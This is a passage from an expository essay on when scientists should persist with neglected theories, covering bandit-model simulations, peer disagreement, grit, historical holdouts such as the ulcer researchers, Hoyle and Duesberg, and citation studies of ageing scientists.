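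This reply partly answers Santana's worry that scientists who defend theories strategically may have to mislead their colleagues. If everyone understands the practice, Ellie misleads nobody. People outside the field may not, though, and could easily mistake her advocacy for an expert's honest opinion. Fleisher accepts this risk for the sake of lively debate, and says researchers should follow their beliefs when they advise on public policy.

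### Leaving exploration to others

A scientist can see that a neglected theory deserves testing and still prefer that someone else test it. Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman, whose simulations of random exploration were described earlier, studied this problem in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016). They concluded that scientists who decide for themselves how often to explore will explore less than is best for the community, because each can learn from her colleagues' exploration without exploring herself.

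For example, suppose that ten researchers share all their results, and that testing the neglected theory for a month costs a researcher two successes in her usual work. The table shows what each additional test is worth:

| Test | Benefit to each researcher, in successes | Benefit to all ten | Cost to the person who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
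| Fourth | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

The community would do best with three tests. But a researcher who considers only her own successes would run the first test at most, since with the second she would give up two successes to gain one. Even the first might be delayed, because each researcher would rather wait for a colleague to run it and share the benefit.

Stubborn researchers avoid this problem. Someone who is convinced that the neglected theory is better expects to gain by working on it, so she has no reason to wait for anyone else. Ellie, by contrast, thinks she is working on the less likely theory and has to accept any personal disadvantage for the sake of the field. Fleisher includes this motive in his definition of endorsement, but that doesn't show that many scientists have it. Without it, a community would have to rely on other incentives, such as credit for being first or grants for neglected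 work.

### Disagreement between equals

If scientists can pursue theories they don't believe, they may also be able to give each other's opinions more weight without putting research at risk. Philosophers have debated how much weight other people's opinions deserve, mostly by considering disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who are equally well placed to judge a question.

In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. At least one is wrong, and neither has any special reason to think it is the other. According to conciliationism, both should become less confident and move towards the other's answer. On the steadfast view, a person may keep her opinion.

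Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, point out that many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) would call a steadfast scientist irrational, while philosophers of science often praise her. Their main example is a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic between the epidemiologists Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke, neither of whom gave way. The two disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die and whether strict measures would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run.

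Cocchiaro and Trpin consider several ways to excuse scientists from conciliating, and reject them all:

- Scientists may never be exact equals, but neither are friends in a restaurant. Two people need only be in equally good positions to judge the question.
- The evidence may allow more than one reasonable opinion. Even so, at least one of two conflicting opinions must be less accurate, and neither person knows whose it is.
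- A scientist might conclude from the disagreement that her opponent is less competent than she thought. By the same reasoning, an undergraduate could dismiss two professors who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.
- One of them may have the majority on his side. Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but it was too early to tell, and those he knew may have shared his background.

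But they also accept that a community can benefit when scientists stand firm, and conclude that scientists face real pressure both to stand firm and to conciliate. Standing firm makes more sense when more evidence is coming and the community benefits from having several approaches, while conciliating makes more sense when the question is a simple matter of fact and new evidence is unlikely. When a decision is urgent, either response may be reasonable.

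Separating what scientists believe from what they work on resolves much of the puzzle. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt defended steadfastness using the example of a dispute about small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. Some researchers thought the skeletons belonged to a new human species, and others thought they came from modern humans with a disease. De Cruz and De Smedt argued that the disagreement led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions. Justin and colleagues reply that these are benefits of continuing an inquiry, not of keeping a belief. Two teams could each consider both explanations equally likely and still investigate different ones.

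Conciliationists can use the same distinction to defend their own theory. Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard its supporters should become less sure of it. Fleisher argues in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* that they can still endorse the theory, and so keep defending it even though they are less confident that it is true.

The distinction between pursuing a theory and believing it is a weaker excuse for Ferguson and Giesecke, because they were taking part in a public debate about what governments should do. They could have continued their different lines of research while telling governments how uncertain they were.

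### Three belief rules and three choice rules

Separating belief from work helps only if scientists sometimes work on theories they don't consider the best. If they never do, changing their beliefs will also change their research. Justin and colleagues, whose bandit simulations were discussed earlier under shared opinions, tested this by varying how researchers respond to disagreement and how they choose what to work on.

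Their groups had 3 to 12 members in a complete network, and the two theories succeeded 50.1% and 50% of the time. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round for 10,000 rounds. The starting values of α and β were between 1 and 250, so a typical starting belief counted for about 250 trials. After updating on everyone's results, the researchers told each other their estimates and responded in one of three ways:

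- Steadfast researchers ignored their colleagues' estimates.
- Under belief conciliation, everyone adopted the group's average estimate.
- Under resilience conciliation, each researcher kept her estimate but held it less firmly. She added up the differences between her estimate and each colleague's, multiplied the total by 10,000, and subtracted the result from α+β. For example, if her belief counted for 5,000 trials and two colleagues differed from her by 0.01 and 0.02, it would now count for 4,700.

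Justin and colleagues combined each of these with three ways of choosing a theory. Simulated researchers either always tested the theory they rated higher, tested the other one 0.5% of the time, or had ten rounds of inertia. The team ran each combination 1,000 times and counted a run as a success if the whole group was testing the better theory at the end.

| How researchers chose a theory | Result |
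|---|---|
| Always the one they rated higher | Steadfast groups did clearly better than both kinds of conciliatory group |
| The other one 0.5% of the time | Steadfast and conciliatory groups did equally well |
| Inertia of ten rounds | All groups did better than without inertia, and steadfast groups still did best |
| Inertia of 50 rounds, groups of ten | 95.7% success for steadfast groups and 93.1% for conciliatory ones |

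The 2.6 percentage point difference in the last case is probably not just chance, but it is small, and it shrank further with even longer inertia.

Averaging can be harmful. Suppose three researchers rate the worse theory at 0.50 and the better one at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.48. If they are steadfast, the first keeps testing the better theory. If they average their estimates, they all rate it at about 0.497 and abandon it. Resilience conciliation has a similar but more gradual effect, because researchers who hold their beliefs less firmly respond more to the same shared results.

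Random exploration prevents this. If each of ten researchers tests the other theory 0.5% of the time, together they will run about 500,000 trials of it over 10,000 rounds. This is enough to measure its success rate with a standard error of 0.0007, which is smaller than the gap between the two theories' success rates. A group of three would run only 150,000 trials, with a standard error of 0.0013. This may help explain why groups of most sizes still failed occasionally.

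Exploration also sacrifices few successes. Once the ten researchers have settled on the better theory, they lose about one success every 20 rounds by testing the worse one. A permanent holdout for the worse theory would lose one every round and produce 20 times as much data, which is more than the community would need.

Ten rounds of inertia are too few to measure such a small gap, as an earlier example showed, but 50 are almost enough. If five of ten researchers start on the better theory and stay with it for 50 rounds, they run 250,000 trials, which gives a standard error of about 0.001, roughly the size of the gap. By then they have learned much of what steadfastness would have helped them learn.

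The model probably understates the value of listening to colleagues. In the model, everyone sees the same results, so researchers disagree only because they started with different random beliefs. In a real dispute, a colleague may disagree because she has noticed a flaw in an experiment or has relevant experience that is hard to write down. Her opinion would then contain information that her data does not.

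An earlier simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven produced nearly the opposite result. His conciliatory agents moved towards the truth more slowly than steadfast ones but ended up closer to it on average. Every agent receives a noisy measurement of the truth in each round, whatever she believes. Averaging opinions cancels some of the noise, and the group keeps receiving evidence even if it agrees too early. Steadfast beliefs therefore seem useful mainly when researchers would otherwise stop testing one of the theories.

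### Whether years of work require conviction

Simulated researchers never get discouraged, but real ones may have to work on a theory for years before they have anything to show for it, and perhaps only people who believe in the theory will do this.

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, give some support to this objection. They argue that people often abandon difficult goals because setbacks make them doubt they will succeed, rather than because they lack willpower. A graduate student whose papers keep getting rejected may take the rejections as evidence that she isn't good enough, while someone with grit tends to interpret the same rejections in a way that keeps her confident. Morton and Paul think this can be reasonable up to a point, because commitment to a goal can legitimately affect how a person reasons about evidence that she will fail. But they think some people persevere out of delusional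 optimism and ought to quit.

Morton and Paul say that a person can reasonably persevere without being anywhere near certain of success, as long as she doesn't think another option is better overall. Ellie could therefore reasonably keep working on her theory, even though she doubted it from the start and lacked the confidence that might keep other people going. In the earlier example, a year's work on the neglected theory was the best use of the money even though it had only a 2% chance of producing a treatment.

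Ellie can also be confident in her project without being confident in her theory. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the moths signal to each other, and a 90% chance that five years of experiments will settle the question. If she considers a clear negative answer a success, she has good reason to expect success. This works less well in fields where scientists build careers only by being right, because a negative answer would feel like failure and she might lose a job over it.

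Hope may keep people going even when they expect to fail. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (Rioux 2022) describes two aspiring novelists, both rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and both think it unlikely, but only one keeps submitting his manuscript. According to Rioux, this novelist persists because he pays more attention to how good success would be than to the odds against it.

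She argues that this can be rational, using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows people to differ in how much weight they give to a small chance of a very good outcome. Suppose an ordinary job is worth 20, and a novel has a 10% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The novel's expected value is only 10. But someone inclined to take risks might agree that the chance is 10% and still give success a weight of 30%, which makes the novel worth 30, more than the job.

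A scientist could be hopeful about an unlikely theory in the same way, which would keep her working without distorting her view of the evidence. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects to Morton and Paul that it is hard to reconcile how a person reasons before she commits to a goal with how she reasons afterwards. Hope would avoid this objection, because a hopeful scientist can assess her theory's chances by the same standard before and after she starts work on it.

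These are philosophical arguments, and their examples are mostly novelists, students and athletes. They don't show whether scientists who believe their theories persist longer than those who don't. Fleisher gives the example of Larson, a leading Oxford scientist who advocates a theory despite having quite low confidence in it. This suggests that conviction isn't always necessary, but one example can't show how common such cases are.

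It may also be hard to defend a theory for years without coming to believe it. The experiments on reasoning showed that people judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's, and Ellie will spend much of her career arguing for signalling moths. If she comes to believe the theory, she may work harder and worry less about what she gives up by pursuing it. But she will also be more likely to continue after the evidence has made the theory not worth pursuing.

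## Scientific holdouts who proved right or wrong

Philosophers often defend stubborn scientists with historical examples, especially the doctors who blamed bacteria for peptic ulcers and the geologists who believed in continental drift. Judging these examples requires knowing what evidence counted against the holdouts, whether they produced new results, whether other scientists used those results, and what ended the dispute. The same questions apply to holdouts who were wrong, such as Joseph Priestley, Fred Hoyle and Peter Duesberg.

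### When doctors gave up on bacteria

Zollman and other modellers usually say that doctors gave up the bacterial theory of ulcers because of the 1954 study mentioned earlier. In that study, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, doubt this account. They searched the text of 162 English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Acid was mentioned in 145 of them, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those four discussed bacteria in any detail. They also searched a medical database for articles on ulcers that mentioned bacteria, and found 10 among about 2,600 from 1943 to 1953 and 13 among about 3,250 from 1954 to 1964. The share was about 0.4% in both periods, so Palmer can hardly have caused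 the theory's decline, at least among people who published in English.

Earlier supporters of the bacterial theory of ulcers seem to have done it more harm. In the 1900s and 1910s, two researchers blamed different bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the bacteria spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended removing the infected tissue. By 1940 his theory was in disrepute. Meanwhile, the surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself, and from 1943 he treated them successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion.

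If this is right, Zollman's example doesn't show that sharing too much information can mislead a community. Radomski and colleagues think another example will be hard to find. It would have to involve a community that abandoned the better theory mainly because misleading results had spread widely, and most such results cause a controversy instead. They add that when more people read a flawed study, more people can notice the flaw.

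Hardly anyone seems to have noticed Palmer's study. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer attribute his failure to find bacteria to his stain, which shows tissue structure well but spiral bacteria poorly. Two researchers had recommended a silver stain in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that information about ulcers spread too little rather than too much. But if almost nobody was still working on bacteria, few people had a reason to check the stain. A few committed supporters of the bacterial theory might have checked it, so the case gives some support to the argument for stubbornness even if Palmer's study didn't cause the theory to be abandoned.

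### A holdout who changed nothing

In 1958 John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in the Greek town of Missolonghi, treated his own bleeding ulcer with antibiotics and recovered. *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié* (Berche, 2021) describes how he tried combinations of drugs on his patients, patented the best one in 1961, and had treated nearly 30,000 people by his death in 1980. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, the Greek authorities refused to approve his drug, and the Athens Medical Association fined him.

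Other doctors had good reasons to doubt Lykoudis. The medical blog Science-Based Medicine points out that he never identified a bacterium and that his surviving notes on thousands of patients do not record how each one fared. In later trials, about 30% of ulcers healed on a placebo. At that rate, about 9,000 of 30,000 ulcer patients given a useless drug would recover, and many would credit the drug.

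Science-Based Medicine compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with diets, enzymes and coffee enemas. Both men relied on testimonials, fought with regulators, found political allies and asked for a proper trial. In the comparison Gonzalez eventually got, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his treatment lived for a median of 4.3 months, against 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.

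Lykoudis never got a trial of his drug. In 1967 he proposed that a state hospital treat 50 patients with it and 50 in the usual way. In a trial that began in 1985, ulcers healed in 92% of patients whose bacteria had disappeared and in 61% of the rest. If Lykoudis's drug had worked as well, about 46 of his 50 patients would have recovered, compared with about 30 of the others, a difference of roughly four standard errors. That gap is far larger than the one in the bandit model, so 100 patients would probably have been enough to detect it.

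### Warren and Marshall

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, had learned as a student that bacteria do not grow in the stomach. In June 1979 he noticed a thin blue line on a stomach biopsy. He applied a silver stain and saw that the line was made up of curved bacteria. Warren (2005), in *Helicobacter*, recalls that his colleagues doubted that the bacteria were important and challenged him to find more cases. He eventually found the bacteria in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined.

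In 1982 the pathologist Robin Warren and a trainee doctor, Barry Marshall, studied 100 patients and found the bacteria now called *Helicobacter pylori* in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. *The Lancet* wanted to publish their paper but couldn't find reviewers who believed it. The microbiologist Martin Skirrow then repeated the work in his own laboratory, got similar results and told the editors, who published the paper unaltered in 1984.

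Most of the profession took another ten years to accept that bacteria caused ulcers, though not all of the delay was stubbornness. Acid-reducing drugs healed over 90% of ulcers, although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking them. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, judges that the evidence for a bacterial cause was still "meager" in the mid-1980s. Marshall had made himself ill by drinking a culture of the bacteria, but he developed stomach inflammation, not an ulcer. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

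Microbiologists, who had no theory of ulcers to defend, took up research on the bacteria before gastroenterologists did. Better trials followed, and in 1994 a neutral panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria.

Warren and Marshall were determined, but their work on the bacterial theory of ulcers began with a new observation by Warren, not with an effort to keep a dying theory alive. Warren could make the observation because doctors had begun to use flexible endoscopes and were sending him fresh samples of stomach tissue. Lykoudis is closer to the holdout in the models, since he worked on the theory for two decades while nearly everyone else ignored it, and he had no part in its return.

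### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Rocks and fossils matched across the South Atlantic, and traces of ancient climates made more sense if the continents had moved. But Wegener supposed that rigid continents pushed through the ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and others argued that this was impossible.

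Geologists took sides rather than suspending judgement, and Solomon argues in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* that their reasons had much to do with their own careers. Supporters had often done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere, where they had seen the matching rocks for themselves. Opponents played down that evidence and were often impressed by Jeffreys's prestige and mathematics. In *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning* (1992), Solomon had already connected this history with psychological research on biases in reasoning, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. She argued that one should judge the result for the community, not each geologist's reasoning.

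On her account, bias on both sides kept both theories under consideration. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who had worked in the Southern Hemisphere, suggested that slow currents of heat beneath the crust could carry the continents. He defended drift in his 1944 textbook, and the young British geologists who later helped develop plate tectonics learned from the book.

The disagreement did not protect continental drift everywhere. Šešelja notes that many North American scientists ridiculed the theory, and that researchers largely abandoned it for 30 years although it was worth pursuing. Solomon doesn't claim that biases alone spread effort well. She thinks that biases in genetics so strongly favoured the view that chromosomes control the cell that important work on other kinds of inheritance went unrecognised for years.

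New evidence from the ocean floor settled the matter in the 1960s. As molten rock cools, it records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If new sea floor forms at a ridge and spreads outwards, the two sides should have matching magnetic stripes, and survey ships found them. Solomon observes that specialists tended to accept drift sooner the closer their own work was to this evidence, with continental geologists last. She considers the final agreement justified because by then plate tectonics explained everything its rivals did and more. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* objects that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met this standard.

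The holdouts' contribution is hard to measure. Holmes gave drift a better mechanism and introduced a generation of readers to it. But much of the decisive magnetic evidence came from people who were not trying to defend drift, and some came from opponents. James Heirtzler, whom Solomon lists among those who resisted drift, helped publish one of the most convincing sets of magnetic stripes in 1966.

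### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot do some very simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Interest fell, then revived in the 1980s when researchers learned to train networks with several layers. It fell again in the late 1990s. By then other methods did as well or better on the small data sets available, and had a clearer mathematical theory.

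Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. They produced new results throughout, including a system that read handwritten cheques. From 2004 a small Canadian research programme helped to pay for the work. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a contest for programs that name the objects in photographs. Their network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Anyone could check the result on the same photographs, and within about two years nearly all the leading entries used neural networks.

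The researchers who kept working on neural networks are probably the closest historical match to the permanent holdout whose results finally convert her colleagues. However, the method's chances of success had changed. The network that converted the sceptics learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on fast graphics processors, and nobody had either in 1995. The sceptics may well have been right about which method worked best at the time. The holdouts preserved the necessary skills until neural networks became practical, a benefit that models with fixed success rates leave out.

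### Priestley and Hoyle

The English chemist Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, but he explained it using the phlogiston theory of burning. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier's rival oxygen theory explained why metals gain weight when they burn, and by the 1790s chemists had also made water from hydrogen and oxygen and split it back into the two gases. Priestley was still defending phlogiston when he died in 1804.

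Priestley's objections included a real difficulty for Lavoisier's theory. When he heated iron oxide with charcoal, he got a flammable gas that chemists took for hydrogen, although on Lavoisier's theory neither ingredient contained any. In 1801 William Cruickshank replied to Priestley by showing that the gas was a compound of carbon and oxygen, now called carbon monoxide. Answering Priestley improved the new chemistry. Šešelja, citing the philosopher Hasok Chang, lists phlogiston among the theories that scientists dismissed too early.

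Fred Hoyle contributed a great deal to the Big Bang theory, which replaced his own steady-state theory. In 1948 he, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed that the universe has no beginning and always looks much the same, because new matter forms as it expands. This had an advantage over the Big Bang theory at the time, because if the Big Bang theory was right, astronomers' measurements of the expansion implied that the universe was younger than the earth. The radio astronomer Martin Ryle announced the first evidence against the steady-state theory in 1955. His survey showed more faint radio sources than the theory allowed, but many of the sources in it turned out to be errors.

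If there was no Big Bang, the chemical elements had to come from somewhere else, and Hoyle argued that they formed in stars. In 1953 he predicted an unknown energy state of the carbon nucleus, without which stars could make very little carbon, and experimenters found it. George Gamow, the Big Bang's leading defender, had hoped the Big Bang would explain all the elements. Astronomers now think it produced hydrogen and most of the helium, while carbon and most heavier elements came from stars.

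Ryle's later counts were more reliable, and in 1965 astronomers reported faint microwave radiation coming from every direction, which the Big Bang theory had predicted. Most supporters of the steady state theory then abandoned it. Hoyle defended versions of it until his death in 2001, at one point suggesting that tiny iron needles in space turned starlight into microwaves. Astronomy would probably have lost little if he had stopped defending the theory in 1970.

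### Duesberg and the South African deaths

Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and the anti-HIV drug AZT. Some of his original objections were reasonable questions, such as how a virus that seemed to infect so few cells could destroy the immune system.

Within about ten years, researchers had answered Peter Duesberg's arguments that HIV does not cause AIDS. A particularly clear test came from British men with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from the blood products they needed. By the early 1990s, death rates among those with severe haemophilia were about ten times higher if they had HIV. The difference could not be due to haemophilia or its treatment, which both groups shared. From 1996, combinations of drugs that attack the virus sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. Duesberg,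 who mostly reinterpreted other people's data and produced no experimental results to support his own explanation, did not change his mind.

Hardly any AIDS researchers agreed with Duesberg, but South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took his views seriously and put him on an advisory panel in 2000. The government delayed providing drugs against HIV. In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people who received the drugs with the number South Africa could reasonably have treated, and estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. The responsibility lay mainly with the government, and Duesberg was not its only adviser. Still, his views helped to justify a policy for a whole country, an effect missing from the bandit model, where a holdout wastes only her own trials.

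### Telling them apart at the time

| Holdouts | Main evidence against them | New results | Who used the results | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykoudis | Belief that the stomach is sterile; success of acid treatments | Only uncontrolled cases | Nobody | Other people's work, after his death |
| Warren and Marshall | The same | Bacteria, cultures and trials | Microbiologists, then gastroenterologists | Trials and a neutral panel |
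| Supporters of drift | No workable mechanism | Matching rocks; Holmes's mechanism | Some British geologists | Magnetic surveys |
| Neural network researchers | Better results from other methods | Working systems | Few people until 2012 | A public contest |
| Priestley | Weights of burned metals; composition of water | An unexplained gas | His opponents | Most chemists changed sides |
| Hoyle | Radio sources; microwave radiation | The origin of elements in stars | Nearly all astronomers | Microwave radiation |
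| Duesberg | Comparisons of people with and without HIV | Almost none | Politicians | Studies of patients, then effective drugs |

Useful results are a poor guide to which holdouts are right, but a better guide to which ones a community should support. Lykoudis was right, though he had almost no useful results. Hoyle's theory of the universe was wrong, but he produced many results that benefited other scientists, whatever they thought of the theory.

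Personality is no better a guide to which holdouts will prove right. Marshall's critics saw him as a zealot, and Lykoudis behaved much like Gonzalez. Reputation doesn't help either, since Priestley, Hoyle and Duesberg had all done excellent work, whereas Marshall was a trainee.

The kind of evidence against a holdout may be a better guide to whether the holdout is right. Palmer's study depended on an unsuitable stain, the objection to Wegener applied to his mechanism, and Minsky and Papert's proof covered only one kind of network. In each case the general idea could survive even if the criticism was correct. The comparison of haemophiliacs, by contrast, tested Duesberg's central claim that HIV was harmless. But this distinction is much easier to draw with hindsight. Hoyle, for example, thought his critics had refuted only one version of his theory.

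Whether a holdout seems reasonable also depends on when the question is asked. In 1950 Hoyle's theory was a serious contender, and in 1987 Duesberg raised questions that deserved answers. But the evidence against both men kept growing, while Marshall's case grew stronger. An observer could have noticed this difference by waiting, but might have had to wait a long time. Continental drift, which was later accepted, would have looked in 1935 as if it was failing.

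### Which holdouts people remember

Popular history makes holdouts look more reliable than they are. Suppose 1,000 scientists hold out against their colleagues and 20 of them are right. If people remember half of those who were right and 1% of those who were wrong, they will remember about ten of each. Anyone judging by the remembered cases would then think a holdout has an even chance of being right, when the true chance is 2%.

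These numbers are invented, but the medical cases show the same kind of selection. Several people who had seen stomach bacteria or treated ulcers with antibiotics before 1979 are known today mainly because Marshall collected their stories in a book after he proved them right. Doctors have also suspected infections in many other diseases, but the people who spent their careers looking for bacterial causes of those diseases are not celebrated. The author at Science-Based Medicine recalls that as a medical student in the 1970s he would have bet on an infectious cause for rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease and sarcoidosis.

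Some vindicated holdouts were also right for poor reasons. Wegener attributed drift to forces far too weak to cause it and relied on measurements that showed Greenland moving metres a year, when continents move centimetres. Lykoudis began with one case, his own recovery. Hinton argued in 2006 for training networks one layer at a time without labelled examples, but the network that won in 2012 worked without this. In the bandit model, poor reasons do no harm as long as the holdout runs her trials and reports them honestly, but in practice they can discredit a theory, as Wegener's mechanism discredited drift.

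### What cases can show about the models

In the bandit model, a community that has abandoned a theory gets no more evidence about it, but historical cases show that a real community can. Warren found his bacteria in biopsies that doctors had collected for ordinary diagnosis, and geologists learned about drift from ships that were surveying the ocean floor for several purposes. In both cases the community recovered largely because a new instrument produced evidence that people could collect without believing the theory. Where this can happen, a field depends less on its holdouts than it does in the model, though somebody still has to take the evidence seriously.

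The ulcer researchers also had more than two options. Radomski and colleagues describe theories that combined acid with stress, personality and inherited weakness, and some doctors thought several causes worked together. In that case, evidence for one cause need not count against another. A model in which a community chooses between two slot machines cannot represent this kind of disagreement.

But cases can't refute a claim about what is possible. Frey and Šešelja discuss the idea that a model can add a possible explanation for an event, even if it doesn't explain any particular event. The spread of one misleading result remains a possible explanation, although it probably isn't what happened to the bacterial theory. Without a real example, though, it is hard to argue that scientists should worry about it. A handful of famous disputes also can't show how often stubbornness helps. That would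 require statistics on scientists chosen without regard to who turned out to be right.

Historians also can't rerun a dispute without its holdouts. Thagard notes that in 1975, four years before Warren's first biopsy, Steer and Colin-Jones reported bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, but they misidentified the species and failed to grow it in the laboratory. Flexible endoscopes were in general use by then, so someone else would probably have succeeded before long if Warren had listened to his colleagues. It is harder to guess how long computer scientists would have taken to return to neural networks if everyone had abandoned them in 1998.

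## How far real scientists resist new theories

Studies of large groups of scientists are a better guide than famous holdouts to how stubborn scientists usually are. Many of these studies start from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins not by convincing its opponents, but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Nintil's *age and science* quotes a similar, earlier passage by Lavoisier about phlogiston, in which he expected older chemists to struggle with his ideas but was pleased that the young were studying chemistry "without prejudice".

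Planck's remark implies two testable claims, that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones and that fields change when their leaders die.

### Age and the acceptance of new theories

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the first claim on British scientists' responses to Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). The study tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists, according to Hektoen International, until 1869. The great majority came to accept evolution in that time, and age made no difference to how soon they did. But the small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it.

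Later writers have cited this study both for and against Planck. Most older scientists could have changed their minds even with a ten-year difference in average age between the holdouts and everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of scientists hold out, that their average age is 55 and everyone else's is 45, and that ages in both groups have a standard deviation of 12 years. About 70% of the scientists over 55 would still have accepted the theory.

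In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) write that Planck's idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories has found little support whenever anyone has tested it. Besides Hull's study, they cite a 1991 paper by Gorham on the physicist James Jeans's conversion and a 1995 study by Levin, Stephan and Walker. Age also had only a weak influence on whether economic historians accepted statistical methods.

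Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) suggests that the older geologists may have had broader experience or less to lose. A young geologist who supports a theory her colleagues consider absurd may not get a job, a risk that a professor near retirement doesn't face. So the date on which a scientist publicly accepts a theory depends on her career as well as her beliefs.

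### What citations show about ageing

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans followed about 1.1 million scientists with careers of at least 20 years. Over a 40-year career, the average age of the papers they cited rose from eight years to twelve. Their research topics also changed less from year to year as their careers went on.

Citing old papers is good evidence that scientists stay with what they know, but weak evidence that they reject new ideas, because someone who has worked on a problem for 30 years has more old papers to cite, including her own.

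Cui and colleagues also found that scientists criticize more as they age. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over 30 years, and critical citations came disproportionately from scientists older than the people they cited. James Evans, one of the team, says in Steimer (2026), *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas. That seems too strong, because the study counted as critical any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work. Even real criticism need not be resistance, since a new theory's supporters may learn from it.

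In 2026 Evans and his colleagues published a larger study in *Science*, covering 12.5 million scientists. It concluded that older scientists make more new connections between existing ideas but produce less "disruptive" work, which replaces old ideas. The study measured disruption with the formula

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references.

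Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index measures citing habits. A paper with only three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and no other papers cite those references. In the study's own data, 57.5% of papers from Iraq counted as disruptive, compared with 26.9% from China, though scientists in both countries had been publishing for just over five years on average. If the index can differ this much between groups of similar career age, a difference between young and old scientists may also have little to do with new ideas.

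Larrègue and Gingras also question the evidence that American science aged because, after 1994, universities could no longer force professors to retire. American papers cited significantly older work than British papers only in 1998 and 1999, and the difference was only about 0.3 years.

Other findings depend on how one measures disruption. Wang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, reports on a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of over 40 years. They became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as they aged. But the chance that a paper was disruptive and was not displaced by later work rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after 40 years. The rise may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract more citations and funding. A young scientist with a radical idea may also invite a senior colleague as a co-author, and the data can't show which of them had the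 idea.

How often scientists change fields may matter more than their age. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, compared scientists who kept entering new fields with those who specialized. Scores on the same doubtful disruption index fell with age in both groups, but late-career generalists scored about as high as early-career specialists. Lin and colleagues also found, without using this index, that the paper a specialist cites most often is more likely to be one she met early in her career.

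### Staying with old methods after 2012

Bao and colleagues studied persistence during a change of method, the rise of deep learning described in the previous section. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the two main machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they compared the text of each researcher's new papers with her earlier ones and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The average score was about 41.

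Before 2013, persistence had no clear relationship with how often others cited a researcher's papers. Afterwards, in years when a researcher's work was ten points closer to her earlier papers, its citation rank was about 1.8 percentile points lower, but she also published roughly 0.3 more papers at these conferences. Researchers who had been successful before the change, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly.

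A specialist in another method could accept the 2012 deep learning results and still continue with what she did best, because retraining would take time and mean fewer publications. This is close to inertia in the bandit model. The lower citation rank doesn't show that persistence harmed the field, since a researcher who keeps testing a neglected method may help everyone while losing citations herself.

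### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's second claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Their average age at death was 61. The researchers divided these scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields, each made up of papers on similar topics, and matched these with 31,142 subfields in which a comparable scientist had not died. They then compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups, which removes trends that affected both. They left out the eminent scientists' own papers.

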